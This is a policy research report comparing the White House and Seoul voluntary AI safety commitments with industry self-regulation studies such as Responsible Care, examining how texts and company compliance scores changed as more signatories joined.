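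Such a programme is open to adverse selection, in which poor performers join to benefit from the group's reputation. A company with a bad record gains more from a respected label than one that customers and regulators already trust. If outsiders can't tell members apart, that company can benefit from the label without improving. Enough such members would make the label worthless and give better companies less reason to stay. A related problem is moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort after joining because membership protects it from scrutiny. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems alongside free riding, and notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

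King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested these ideas using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant's total with what its size and type of production would predict. Depth in practice was how much more members improved than non-members.

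When the programme began, members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger and better known, which King and Lenox had expected because a company with a famous name loses more when the public turns against its industry.

Members reduced their emissions, relative to others in their sector, more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

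The programme also grew, from 130 members in the sample in 1990 to 160 in 1996, so it offers evidence on the effect of breadth. King and Lenox looked for signs that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving, and found neither. Companies that joined later resembled existing members. They were dirtier than companies that stayed out, but so were the founders. The programme had adverse selection from the start, and expansion didn't noticeably worsen it.

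These comparisons have limits. The programme covered more than toxic emissions, and King and Lenox's main comparison explains less than 7 percent of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Non-members are an imperfect guide to what members would have done without the programme. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison understates what the programme achieved.

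### What makes a label worth having

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski explain programmes like this as clubs, notably in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). A club offers its members a shared benefit that outsiders don't get, in this case a good reputation. Stricter entry terms make membership more expensive, so fewer companies join, but customers and regulators can learn more from the label about those that do. Across programmes, club theory predicts a trade-off between how many companies join and how much is required of them. But it doesn't imply that each additional member weakens a programme whose terms stay fixed. If new members meet the standard, they can even make the label more valuable by making it better known.

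That condition depends on checking. Since 2000, the United Nations Global Compact has asked companies to follow broad principles on matters such as human rights and the environment, and to report their own progress. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash used outside ratings to study the conduct of almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the more fundamental and costly measures, and improved only on superficial ones. As with Responsible Care, companies chose whether to join, so the ratings can't fully separate the effects of membership from other differences between members and non-members.

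King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in a study they cite. The institute dealt with fewer companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and it could call on a government regulator. It twice passed its private assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, because several were present at once. King summarises his research in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), where he writes that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

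Responsible Care later moved in this direction. According to a reply in the Duke Chronicle to the research, a new management system had replaced the old codes, and the industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The association kept its members while asking more of them, at least on paper. A programme can therefore start with weak terms and tighten them later, although companies that joined because the label was easy to get have reason to resist.

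### How much carries over to AI companies

Joining a treaty usually takes more time and effort than signing a pledge. A government may need its legislature's approval and may have to change domestic law, whereas a company can accept a voluntary commitment in a day. The 30 percent fall in ratifications that Bernauer and colleagues associate with specific targets is therefore a poor guide to how many AI companies a precise promise would deter. Companies that dislike a clause also have good reason to object before the announcement. Any weakening would then happen during drafting, which the environmental study couldn't observe, so comparing successive texts should reveal more than counting who accepted each one.

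The trade findings apply only partly to AI commitments. GATT's members could block new rules and rulings for as long as they belonged, but neither set of AI commitments gives signatories that power. If a host government writes a text and invites companies to accept it, a newcomer can influence the terms only by threatening to stay away. That threat is stronger from a leading developer than from a company few people would miss. The WTO's history suggests that a determined host could also set stricter terms for a large group.

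Chacha and Nussipov's distinction between initial and follow-up agreements is harder to apply to the Seoul commitments, which were a follow-up for the nine companies that had already signed at the White House but an initial agreement for the other seven. Their result would predict no trade-off if the experience of the first nine shaped the text, and some trade-off if the hosts had to accommodate the new seven.

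A handful of companies build most frontier models, which makes the King and Lenox method difficult to repeat. King and Lenox could compare members with more than a thousand non-members in the same industry, but most leading American AI developers have signed, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Concentration may also reduce adverse selection, because journalists, customers and researchers examine the best-known AI companies individually. OpenAI cannot rely on Google's reputation as a small chemical producer could rely on DuPont's. A lesser-known developer has more to gain from appearing on the same list, because few outsiders examine its safety work.

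The hosts also chose whom to invite, so a poor performer couldn't add itself to the White House or Seoul list the way a chemical company could get on its industry's list by joining the trade association. Selecting companies by invitation would limit adverse selection if the hosts chose them for their safety records. But a government may instead choose companies to cover more countries or kinds of business, and those it invites can still decline.

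The argument about compliance holds despite all these differences, because it applies to any organisation that chooses its own promises. The results for Responsible Care and the Global Compact also seem likely to apply, since the AI commitments likewise lack penalties and, in the case of Seoul's risk thresholds, let signatories set their own targets. Those results are a reason to expect little depth in practice from the first signatories as well as the last.

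There is less evidence about companies that join later. Responsible Care grew by about a quarter without attracting a noticeably different kind of company, which counts against assuming that later signatories are always worse. But the second White House round brought in other kinds of business, so this result may not apply to it.

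## What the texts ask for as the lists grow

If adding signatories weakened the AI commitments, the wording should have become softer between July 2023 and May 2024. Governments published three texts in that time, all short enough to compare clause by clause: the original White House commitments, a revised version for the second round of signatories in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments.

### Three texts side by side

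The table marks a clause as common if it sets the same level of conduct for every signatory, and as self-set if each signatory chooses its own level. Many clauses give every company the same duty but don't specify how much is enough. For example, White House signatories all promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the promise names no shared tests or benchmarks. Either a week or a year of testing could satisfy it, so the table counts it as self-set.

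The July column follows the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Of the other two columns, one follows the White House document for the second round and the other follows the text the UK government announced with South Korea.

| Clause | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Common: generative models more powerful than the industry frontier | Common: generative models more powerful than the company's own best | Common: general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
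| Testing | Self-set: internal and external red-teaming for major releases, with attention to five kinds of risk | Self-set: as in July, but each risk only where relevant to the model | Self-set: risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Outside scrutiny | Self-set: independent experts help with red-teaming; rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Self-set: as in July | Self-set: companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all |
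| Model-weight security | Common: access only for staff whose jobs require it. Self-set: other safeguards | As in July | Self-set: companies invest in safeguards and describe their controls |
| Public reporting | Common: a report on each significant new release, including safety tests, limitations and societal risks | Common: as in July | Common: a published safety framework. Self-set: how much else to disclose |
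| Risk thresholds | None | None | Self-set: each company defines which risks are intolerable |
| Promise to stop | None | None | Self-set: no development or deployment if risks would exceed the company's own thresholds |
| Deadline | None | None | Common: framework due by the next summit, in France |
| Monitoring | None | None | Self-set: companies report on themselves; no outside monitor |

In all three texts, each company sets its own terms in most of the clauses that could make it more careful. The clauses that are the same for every company mainly determine which models are covered, what companies have to publish and when. Wang and colleagues found that the White House text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough.

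Critics already considered the text weak when it had only seven signatories. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprinted New York Times report, described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator" and noted that each company could interpret them differently. It cited experts who said the promises reflected what the companies already did. Robert Seamans, writing for New York University's Stern School of Business, also thought companies were probably keeping some of them already. If these critics were right, the text already required too little for later signatories to weaken it much.

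### The change of scope in September 2023

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 made the same eight headline promises as the first seven. The White House fact sheet for that round repeats the July summary almost word for word and doesn't mention any change. But the full September text has a different scope clause, which determines which models the promises cover.

In July, the clause referred to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to surpass. In September, it referred to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced.

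This change brings more models under the promises because it lowers the threshold for covering them. It can look like a looser standard, since a company that once had to compare its models with the industry's best now compares them only with its own, but the scope clause only determines which models are covered.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best model on the market scores 100 on a single measure of power, and the best model from a company well behind the leader scores 60. If that company releases a model that scores 75, the July wording doesn't require it to red-team the model or publish a report on it, because 75 is below the industry's best score of 100. The September wording requires both, because 75 is above the company's own previous best of 60. The change makes little difference to the leader, whose best model is also the industry's best. If the leader releases a model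 that scores 110, it triggers both versions, while a cheaper one that scores 90 triggers neither.

No company's best released model can be better than the industry's best, so a model that passes the July test will normally pass the September one. The exception involves unreleased models, which the September wording could include because it refers to models a company has "produced". If the leader has an unreleased model that scores 130 and releases one that scores 110, the July wording applies to the 110 model, but the September wording, read literally, does not. Neither version includes a way to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, so the company makes that judgement too.

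The July commitments had a very narrow scope in practice. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist observed that they covered only models better than GPT-4, which he considered the best general-purpose system of the day. That would exclude models like Llama 2, which Meta, one of the seven signatories, had released that week. Fist thought the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems, but that it would be nearly impossible to get similar promises from everyone who could make narrower systems, because there were so many such developers.

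Officials' comments to reporters in September fit the idea that the White House wanted to extend the promises to companies behind the leaders. In *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, Saenz reported for CNN that a senior official had contrasted the July companies, which trained large AI systems, with a "broader swath of the industry" in the new round. That round included companies that sell to other businesses or serve creative work. An official also told the Washington Post that the commitments would apply to each company's next released system, according to an excerpt on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. The text of the commitments exempts a next system less powerful than the company's current best, but the official's statement suggests that officials meant the newcomers' promises to take effect soon.

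If the eight newcomers had signed the July text, several of its promises might never have applied to them. They would still have had to join a forum for sharing safety practices and support research on societal risks, because the scope clause limits only the promises that mention particular models. Even the September wording does little to bind a company that builds its products on other developers' models, since that company may never produce a model of its own.

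It is unclear whether the first seven companies moved to the September wording. Wang and colleagues write that the White House modified the scope of the commitments, while the fact sheet presents the second round as promises by eight companies. If the first seven kept the July text, adding the newcomers didn't change the terms for the original group. If they moved to the September text, their promises covered more of their models, except for unreleased ones. Neither possibility fits the claim that a longer list weakened what earlier members had promised.

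### Smaller edits in the September text

Other additions in September do look like concessions. The July text lists five areas for red-teaming: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the use of tools and other systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. In the September text, companies commit to giving these areas significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition is sensible for an image generator, which has no obvious connection to radiological weapons. But the company decides what is relevant, so the developer of a general-purpose model could use the condition to skip an awkward test.

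The September text also mentions privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations in two places. Companies that handle other businesses' data would have reason to want that. The wording matters less than it would in the promises themselves, because it appears only in a sentence explaining why red-teaming is essential and in another describing what an information-sharing forum can do.

The earlier list of risks may have put some companies off. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender criticised the attention to self-replication as a product of hype about artificial general intelligence. She suggested that Nvidia and IBM might be missing from the July signatories partly because they didn't share that hype. Both signed less than two months later, when the text allowed them to set aside risks that didn't apply to their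 models. If the added phrase persuaded them, this would be a small case of weakened terms, but Bender was guessing at their motives, and the White House may not have asked them in July.

### What Seoul added and left out

Seoul's main additions fill a gap Ee and O'Brien had noticed in the White House commitments, which don't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that a model was dangerous, report the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises.

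Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. They have to check whether a model has crossed these thresholds, monitor how close it is, and describe in advance what they will do if it reaches them. If they can't keep the risks below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. They also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

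The Seoul promises can also take effect earlier in a model's life. The White House red-teaming clause concerns major public releases, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Seoul signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, although they can decide whether to do so before and during training. They also promise to assign staff and resources to the work.

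In other respects Seoul requires less. One sentence covers the subjects of all eight White House promises but omits most of their detail. It drops the duties to join an information-sharing forum and to provide tools that identify a company's AI-generated images and audio, along with the limit on which staff can access model weights. It keeps public reporting on what models can and can't do, but no longer requires the reports to include safety evaluations or adversarial testing results. It also omits the specific references to bias, discrimination and privacy.

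The nine companies on both lists added the Seoul duties to their White House promises, because they had intended those promises to last until regulation took over. The other seven, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu, accepted only this shorter version, so they were full signatories at Seoul but had promised less about model reports than Google or OpenAI had.

The scope also narrowed for companies behind the frontier. Seoul defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On the invented scale, a model that scores 100 when the market's best does too counts under Seoul's definition, though it didn't under the July 2023 wording. The follower's model, at 75, counts under the September wording but not under Seoul's. A Seoul signatory in that position still has to publish a framework, but the promises in it may not apply to any model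 it has built. A model that only generates images also falls outside Seoul's definition, however powerful it is.

The Seoul text may also retreat on government testing. Computer Weekly noted that some companies had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and that Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers concerned had yet to provide access. The Seoul text doesn't require companies to give a government such access, only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. The hosts may have avoided the subject to attract more signatories, or because they expected little from a promise that several of the original companies weren't keeping. Seoul didn't cancel the Bletchley arrangement, so at most it failed to extend it.

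The change of host probably explains some of the additions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide prepared for Bletchley, records that the UK had already encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before that summit. The framework clause therefore continued an existing British policy. The longer and more varied list didn't prevent a more demanding text, but the clause isn't evidence that the longer list produced one.

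### Thresholds that companies set themselves

The promise to stop sounds stricter than anything in the White House commitments, but its strength depends on where each company sets its thresholds. Suppose one company decides it would be intolerable for a model to help a novice make a known biological weapon, while another sets its threshold at helping an expert design a new one. Tests then show that both companies' models can help the novice but not the expert, and neither company can find a way to prevent this. Under the same promise, the first company has to stop and the second can release its model.

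Each company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its precautions are adequate. It can revise its approach as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company could therefore loosen a threshold that one of its models was about to reach and still comply with the text.

The Seoul text places some limits on this freedom. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They should take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and respect relevant international agreements those governments have joined. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. These requirements set no minimum level of caution, and the companies' own documents differ in basic ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and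 Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

In the UK government press release, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many companies to agree "to the same commitments on AI safety", but the companies agreed to the same wording without agreeing to the same thresholds. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the same release, argued that companies' thresholds needed to be interoperable to protect others as well as the companies themselves.

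Governments wanted thresholds that applied more widely. On the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, said companies would decide the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks became severe.

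China took part in the ministers' discussions but didn't sign their statement, whereas the Chinese company Zhipu signed the corporate commitments. This fits the idea that self-set terms are easier to accept than shared ones, but it is only one example, and a government may decline to sign a diplomatic statement for many reasons that don't apply to a company.

Supporters saw some value in companies choosing their own thresholds. In the press release for the corporate commitments, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised their flexibility, while Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes of METR was pleased that many parties had agreed to set out "red lines". A published threshold makes a weak policy easier to spot because critics can compare it with rivals' thresholds and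 ask why it is higher, instead of only arguing about what "robust" testing means.

That depends on how much companies disclose. Computer Weekly pointed out that they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies make that judgment themselves. They are still supposed to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments, so officials might see evidence that the public can't.

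### How the texts fit the models

Gilligan expects larger groups to weaken an agreement when it must set one policy for everyone, but not when levels can differ between members. The September scope clause is an intermediate case. It applies the same rule to every company, but the bar it sets depends on each company's best model. Companies can't choose that bar freely, whereas they do choose their Seoul thresholds. The clause thus let the White House add companies behind the frontier without loosening any terms for the leaders. This is roughly what his argument predicts, although it could have happened without any exchange of concessions.

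Signatories to the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds, so newcomers had no need to weaken the stopping clause. That helps explain how a stricter-sounding promise could appear on a longer list, and also why the promise may have changed little. On paper, its main demand is that signatories write down their thresholds and explain them.

The clauses that set a common standard give more support to the usual worry that longer lists weaken commitments. The White House rules on access to model weights and the contents of model reports were among the few that bound every company to something specific, and the Seoul text dropped both. A more varied group might have resisted such details. But the Seoul text as a whole focuses on severe risks, and it refers to the older White House promises as existing best practice. The drafters may have shortened those promises because nine of the sixteen companies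 had already accepted the full version.

The additions to the Seoul list in February 2025 offer a simpler comparison, because the host and the document stayed the same. Four companies joined after the text was finished, with no visible effect on its terms. The UK government change log records the new names but no change to the text. The deadline also stayed the same, although MLex reported the additions only days before the summit that served as the deadline.

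### Before publication

Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reports that an official who briefed reporters the day before the White House announced the first list expected other companies to recognise the same obligation and said the White House would welcome them. The July text may already have been written with future signatories in mind. If so, comparing it with the September version would miss part of their effect, because a finished text doesn't show what was removed during drafting.

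Outsiders suspected that the companies had influenced the July wording. Bender said its vagueness could reflect what they were willing to accept, and Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop the test others would grade them on. The political economist Victor Menaldo told Michigan Public that established companies could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. If he was right, weak terms were more likely to come from the founders than from the companies that joined later.

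If the first seven companies compromised on anything, it was most likely open models, whose weights anyone can download. The July fact sheet, reproduced by AGORA, states that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this a gaping hole, because anyone who has a model's weights can strip its safeguards. Ee and O'Brien noted that Meta had released some of its most advanced models openly while most of the others had been more reluctant, and they weren't surprised that the announcement contained no consensus. Different business models among only seven companies may therefore have kept a difficult subject out of the text. Ee and O'Brien inferred this from the companies' practices, though, not from earlier drafts.

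Refusals are just as hard to trace. Seamans noticed in 2023 that Apple and xAI were missing from the first list. Apple joined it a year later and xAI signed only at Seoul, but their earlier absence could mean either that they declined an invitation or that they never received one. The same is true of the six companies from the second White House round that didn't sign at Seoul. A company that rejected a strict draft and then accepted a softer one would be listed like any other signatory.

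The texts also don't show what the original seven would have signed alone in May 2024. They accepted the stopping clause alongside nine others, so the larger group didn't make that promise impossible. Alone, they might have agreed on shared thresholds or refused to set any. The officials quoted by reporters could have known what companies had rejected during the talks, but they spoke about what the companies had promised.

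## How White House signatories scored, by date of signing

To find out what companies did after signing the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on the same questions. On average, the companies that signed first scored much higher than those that signed later.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the White House text. Public reporting had the most indicators, with seven, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws had the fewest, with two. They scored sixteen companies, making 480 judgements in all. A company earned a point if its own public documents, found by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand and with an AI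 search service, and checked the documents the service found themselves.

Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent, and all four settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the judgements. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to protect children.

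Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the child protection point for partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A company could act on a commitment and still score zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they do, so a company could keep the others without leaving public evidence. IBM, for example, sells services that detect insider threats but didn't clearly disclose that it used them to protect its own models, so it got no point. Some zeros also depend on labels. OpenAI had a safety and security committee but got no point for empowering its trust and safety team, because its documents didn't mention a team of that kind.

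### The average falls as the list grows

The table shows the percentage of indicators each company satisfied. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in a group spread around their average.

| Signed | Score of each company (%) | Average (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 | 15.6 |
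| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Palantir 46.7, Cohere 43.3, Scale AI 40.0, Adobe 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 | 6.4 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | 13.3 | None |

The first seven companies average 69.0 percent. Adding the eight from September 2023 lowers the average to 56.0 percent, and adding Apple lowers it to 53.3 percent. The first seven companies' scores are the same in all three averages, so the 15.7-point fall is entirely a composition effect. The nine later companies average 41.1 percent, about 28 points below the first seven.

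The published figures differ slightly between versions of the paper. The group averages above come from the conference version, in which Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 53.3 percent in the text but 54 percent in the abstract. The abstract on the proceedings website still has 52 percent, which matches an earlier version that put the September 2023 group at 42.5 percent. That difference amounts to only five of the 480 judgements, all in the September group.

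The conference version also lists 36.7 percent for both Palantir and Scale AI, which would give the September group an average of 42.9 percent instead of 44.6. In the full version, company-by-company tables give Palantir fourteen points, or 46.7 percent, and a chart gives Scale AI 40 percent. Those two scores produce the 44.6 percent average, so this report's table uses them. The conference version's scores for the other six companies match the company-by-company tables.

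Palantir's three extra points are for protecting model weights. The scorers awarded them by default because, as far as they knew, Palantir didn't develop frontier models. The average for that commitment is reported as 22.9 percent with those points and 17 percent without them. The lower figure better indicates how many companies showed that they protect their weights.

### Inflection and the Frontier Model Forum

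Inflection signed on the first day but scored 36.7 percent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. Unlike the rest of the first seven, it didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Each of the Forum's six members scored higher than all ten other signatories. The members averaged 74.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.9, and the others averaged 40.7 percent.

Forum membership therefore predicts a company's score better than its date of signing does. But the two coincide for every company except Inflection, and one company is too few to show which matters more.

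Part of the Forum's advantage comes from the scoring. Members automatically earned two of the thirty points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, members average about 73 percent and the others about 42. The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has other causes.

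The Forum may have helped its members do better, since it has published technical reports partly to make voluntary commitments easier to follow. But its members may simply have been the companies already working on severe risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the same month they signed the White House commitments, while Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A single set of scores from the end of 2024 can't show whether Amazon and Meta improved after joining.

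### Why the first seven scored higher

The gap between the July and September 2023 groups varies greatly by commitment. The percentages in this table come from adding up the scores in the full version's company-by-company tables, which give Scale AI one point fewer than the chart does.

| Commitment | First seven (%) | Next eight (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | 21 | 36 |
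| Sharing information | 75 | 34 | 41 |
| Protecting model weights | 38 | 13, or 0 without Palantir's default points | 26, or 38 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71 | 6 | 65 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Public reporting | 76 | 61 | 15 |
| Research on societal risks | 71 | 41 | 31 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 43 | 33 | 10 |

The first seven had a little more time to act, but probably not enough to affect the scores much. The second group signed only 53 days later and had more than fifteen months before the scoring date. Inflection had as much time as OpenAI but scored less than half as high. A lack of time better explains Apple's score, since it had only five months. Apple had announced that it would label AI-generated images, for example, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had started.

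The commitments may also have suited the first seven better because all of them developed general-purpose models. But the scoring sometimes helped companies when a commitment didn't apply to them. Eight signatories received all four points for marking AI-generated content because their main models didn't produce audio or images. Six of the eight were in the September 2023 group. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 percent on this commitment, and one of them, Apple, scored zero.

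These default points make the two groups look more alike than they were. Excluding the commitments on marking content and protecting weights, the first seven signatories average 68 percent and the next eight average 39 percent. The gap grows from 24 points to 29.

Scores within the September 2023 group also count against a simple version of this explanation. Wang and colleagues assessed Palantir and Scale AI on software products, and the other six companies on their own models. Those six average 45.0 percent, almost the same as the whole group. Cohere, IBM and Stability AI, the three most similar in business to the first seven, average 44.4 percent. If having no models to test were the main problem, the six companies with models should have scored closer to the first seven.

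The rubric may still have been too strict for some companies that did make models. To get the point for covering all the relevant risks in red-teaming, a company had to test for every risk on the White House list, although the September 2023 wording required companies to address a risk only if it was relevant to the model. IBM and Nvidia published safety evaluations but didn't get the point for reporting them because they included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of the eight companies got either point, but giving both to all eight would raise their average only to about 51 percent, leaving a gap of about 18 percentage points.

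Company size alone doesn't explain the scores well, though having more staff to write reports might also help larger companies score higher. Wang and colleagues don't compare companies by size, but they scored OpenAI and Anthropic higher than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are all much larger. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are also large and scored between 50 and 53.3 percent.

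Willingness to publish is harder to rule out, because it affects every score. The gap is 15 points on public reporting, the only commitment to publish information, and 28 points on the other seven combined. Later signatories may have done more on those seven than they disclosed, since those commitments didn't require disclosure. But companies also have commercial reasons to describe what their models can do, and all sixteen earned the point for doing so, which narrows the gap on public reporting.

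In 2024, Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out each commitment, for an MIT Technology Review article that Wang and colleagues cite. Six replied but Inflection didn't, which suggests that its score may partly reflect silence about what it had done. Heikkilä found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which broadly agrees with the scores.

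Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices better matched the commitments. The widest gap in the table, on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, fits this explanation. All of the first seven companies earned at least one of the two points, while Adobe was the only one of the next eight to earn any. A developer whose chatbot has millions of users has more reason to pay people to find its weaknesses than a company selling software to a few large customers.

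The first signatories may also have scored higher because of how the White House chose them. Critics suspected in 2023 that the promises described what those companies already did. If so, a rubric built from the same wording would favour them, even if signing had no effect on any company. The gap would then reflect whom the White House approached first more than weaker commitment among later signatories. The gap also doesn't show adverse selection, in which poor performers join for the reputation, because Wang and colleagues didn't score companies that never signed.

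### One score for each company

Each company has only one score, so these figures can't show whether the first seven changed course after others joined. Their 69 percent in December 2024 could be a fall from a hypothetical 80 percent in September 2023, because a longer list made them complacent. It could also be a rise from a hypothetical 60 percent, because more rivals had accepted the same promises, or no change at all. The composition effect explains why the sixteen companies average less than the first seven, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect on the first seven.

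The scores also can't show that signing changed anything. The search for evidence covered actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Meta earned two points for work on climate change and AI education that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned its child protection point based on a 2019 document. The companies may have continued this work after signing, but the commitments can't have prompted them to start it, so these points aren't evidence of depth.

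Other points came from things companies did after signing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models, and were the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with governments. But they might have signed those agreements without the White House commitments, since the institute was new and companies had by then made similar promises elsewhere. Wang and colleagues recommend Anthropic's public page, which matches its actions to its commitments, as an example. However, one action can count towards several sets of promises, so the page can't show which set led to the action.

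A before-and-after study would have to score each company on the same indicators at several dates before and after signing. It would need several dates before signing because a company that was already improving would probably have scored higher later even if it hadn't signed. Researchers could use archived web pages and hide the dates from the scorers, who might otherwise expect later documents to look better. Missing records would be a problem, since Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites.

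The study would also need similar companies that hadn't signed. Mistral AI and xAI could serve until they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. If the first seven improved faster than those two between July 2023 and May 2024, signing might be part of the reason. But two companies are a small comparison group, and xAI, founded in 2023, would have almost no earlier record. Apple signed ten months after the second group, so researchers could also track it as a non-signatory over that period.

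Measuring how newcomers affected earlier signatories would be even harder. The first two rounds were only 53 days apart, which leaves little time to establish how the first seven signatories behaved on their own. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit followed within two months of the second round, so a change in behavior that autumn could have had several causes.

Competition between particular companies might help separate the effect of the new signatories from that of the executive order. Adobe and Stability AI make image generators, so their signatures should matter more to OpenAI, which makes DALL-E, than to Anthropic, which makes no image models. If OpenAI changed its practices for images but not for text after September 2023, the new signatories would be a more plausible cause than an executive order that applied to both. This comparison would still depend on what companies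 chose to publish, unless auditors or officials could check their records.

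## What Seoul signatories published, and what they later changed

Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. This promise is easier to check than most of the White House ones, because outsiders can see whether a company published its framework, compare it with others and follow later revisions.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR noted in August 2024 that three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before they signed. By about the time of the Paris summit, eleven signatories had a framework, according to an early, undated version of METR's index. That version includes companies that joined the list on 7 February 2025 but shows no framework from Nvidia, which had published one by METR's March 2025 report. The index may date from shortly after the summit,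 so some of the eleven may have published slightly late. xAI had published only a draft.

The table divides the twenty signatories by when they joined. The December figures come from a later version of METR's index.

| Group | Published by about the Paris summit | Published by December 2025 | No framework in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven White House signatories | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | Inflection |
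| Cohere and IBM | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | IBM |
| Seven companies new at Seoul | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four companies added in February 2025 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| All signatories | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | Eight companies |

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR doesn't count either document as a framework for managing severe risks. The other six companies had published no similar document.

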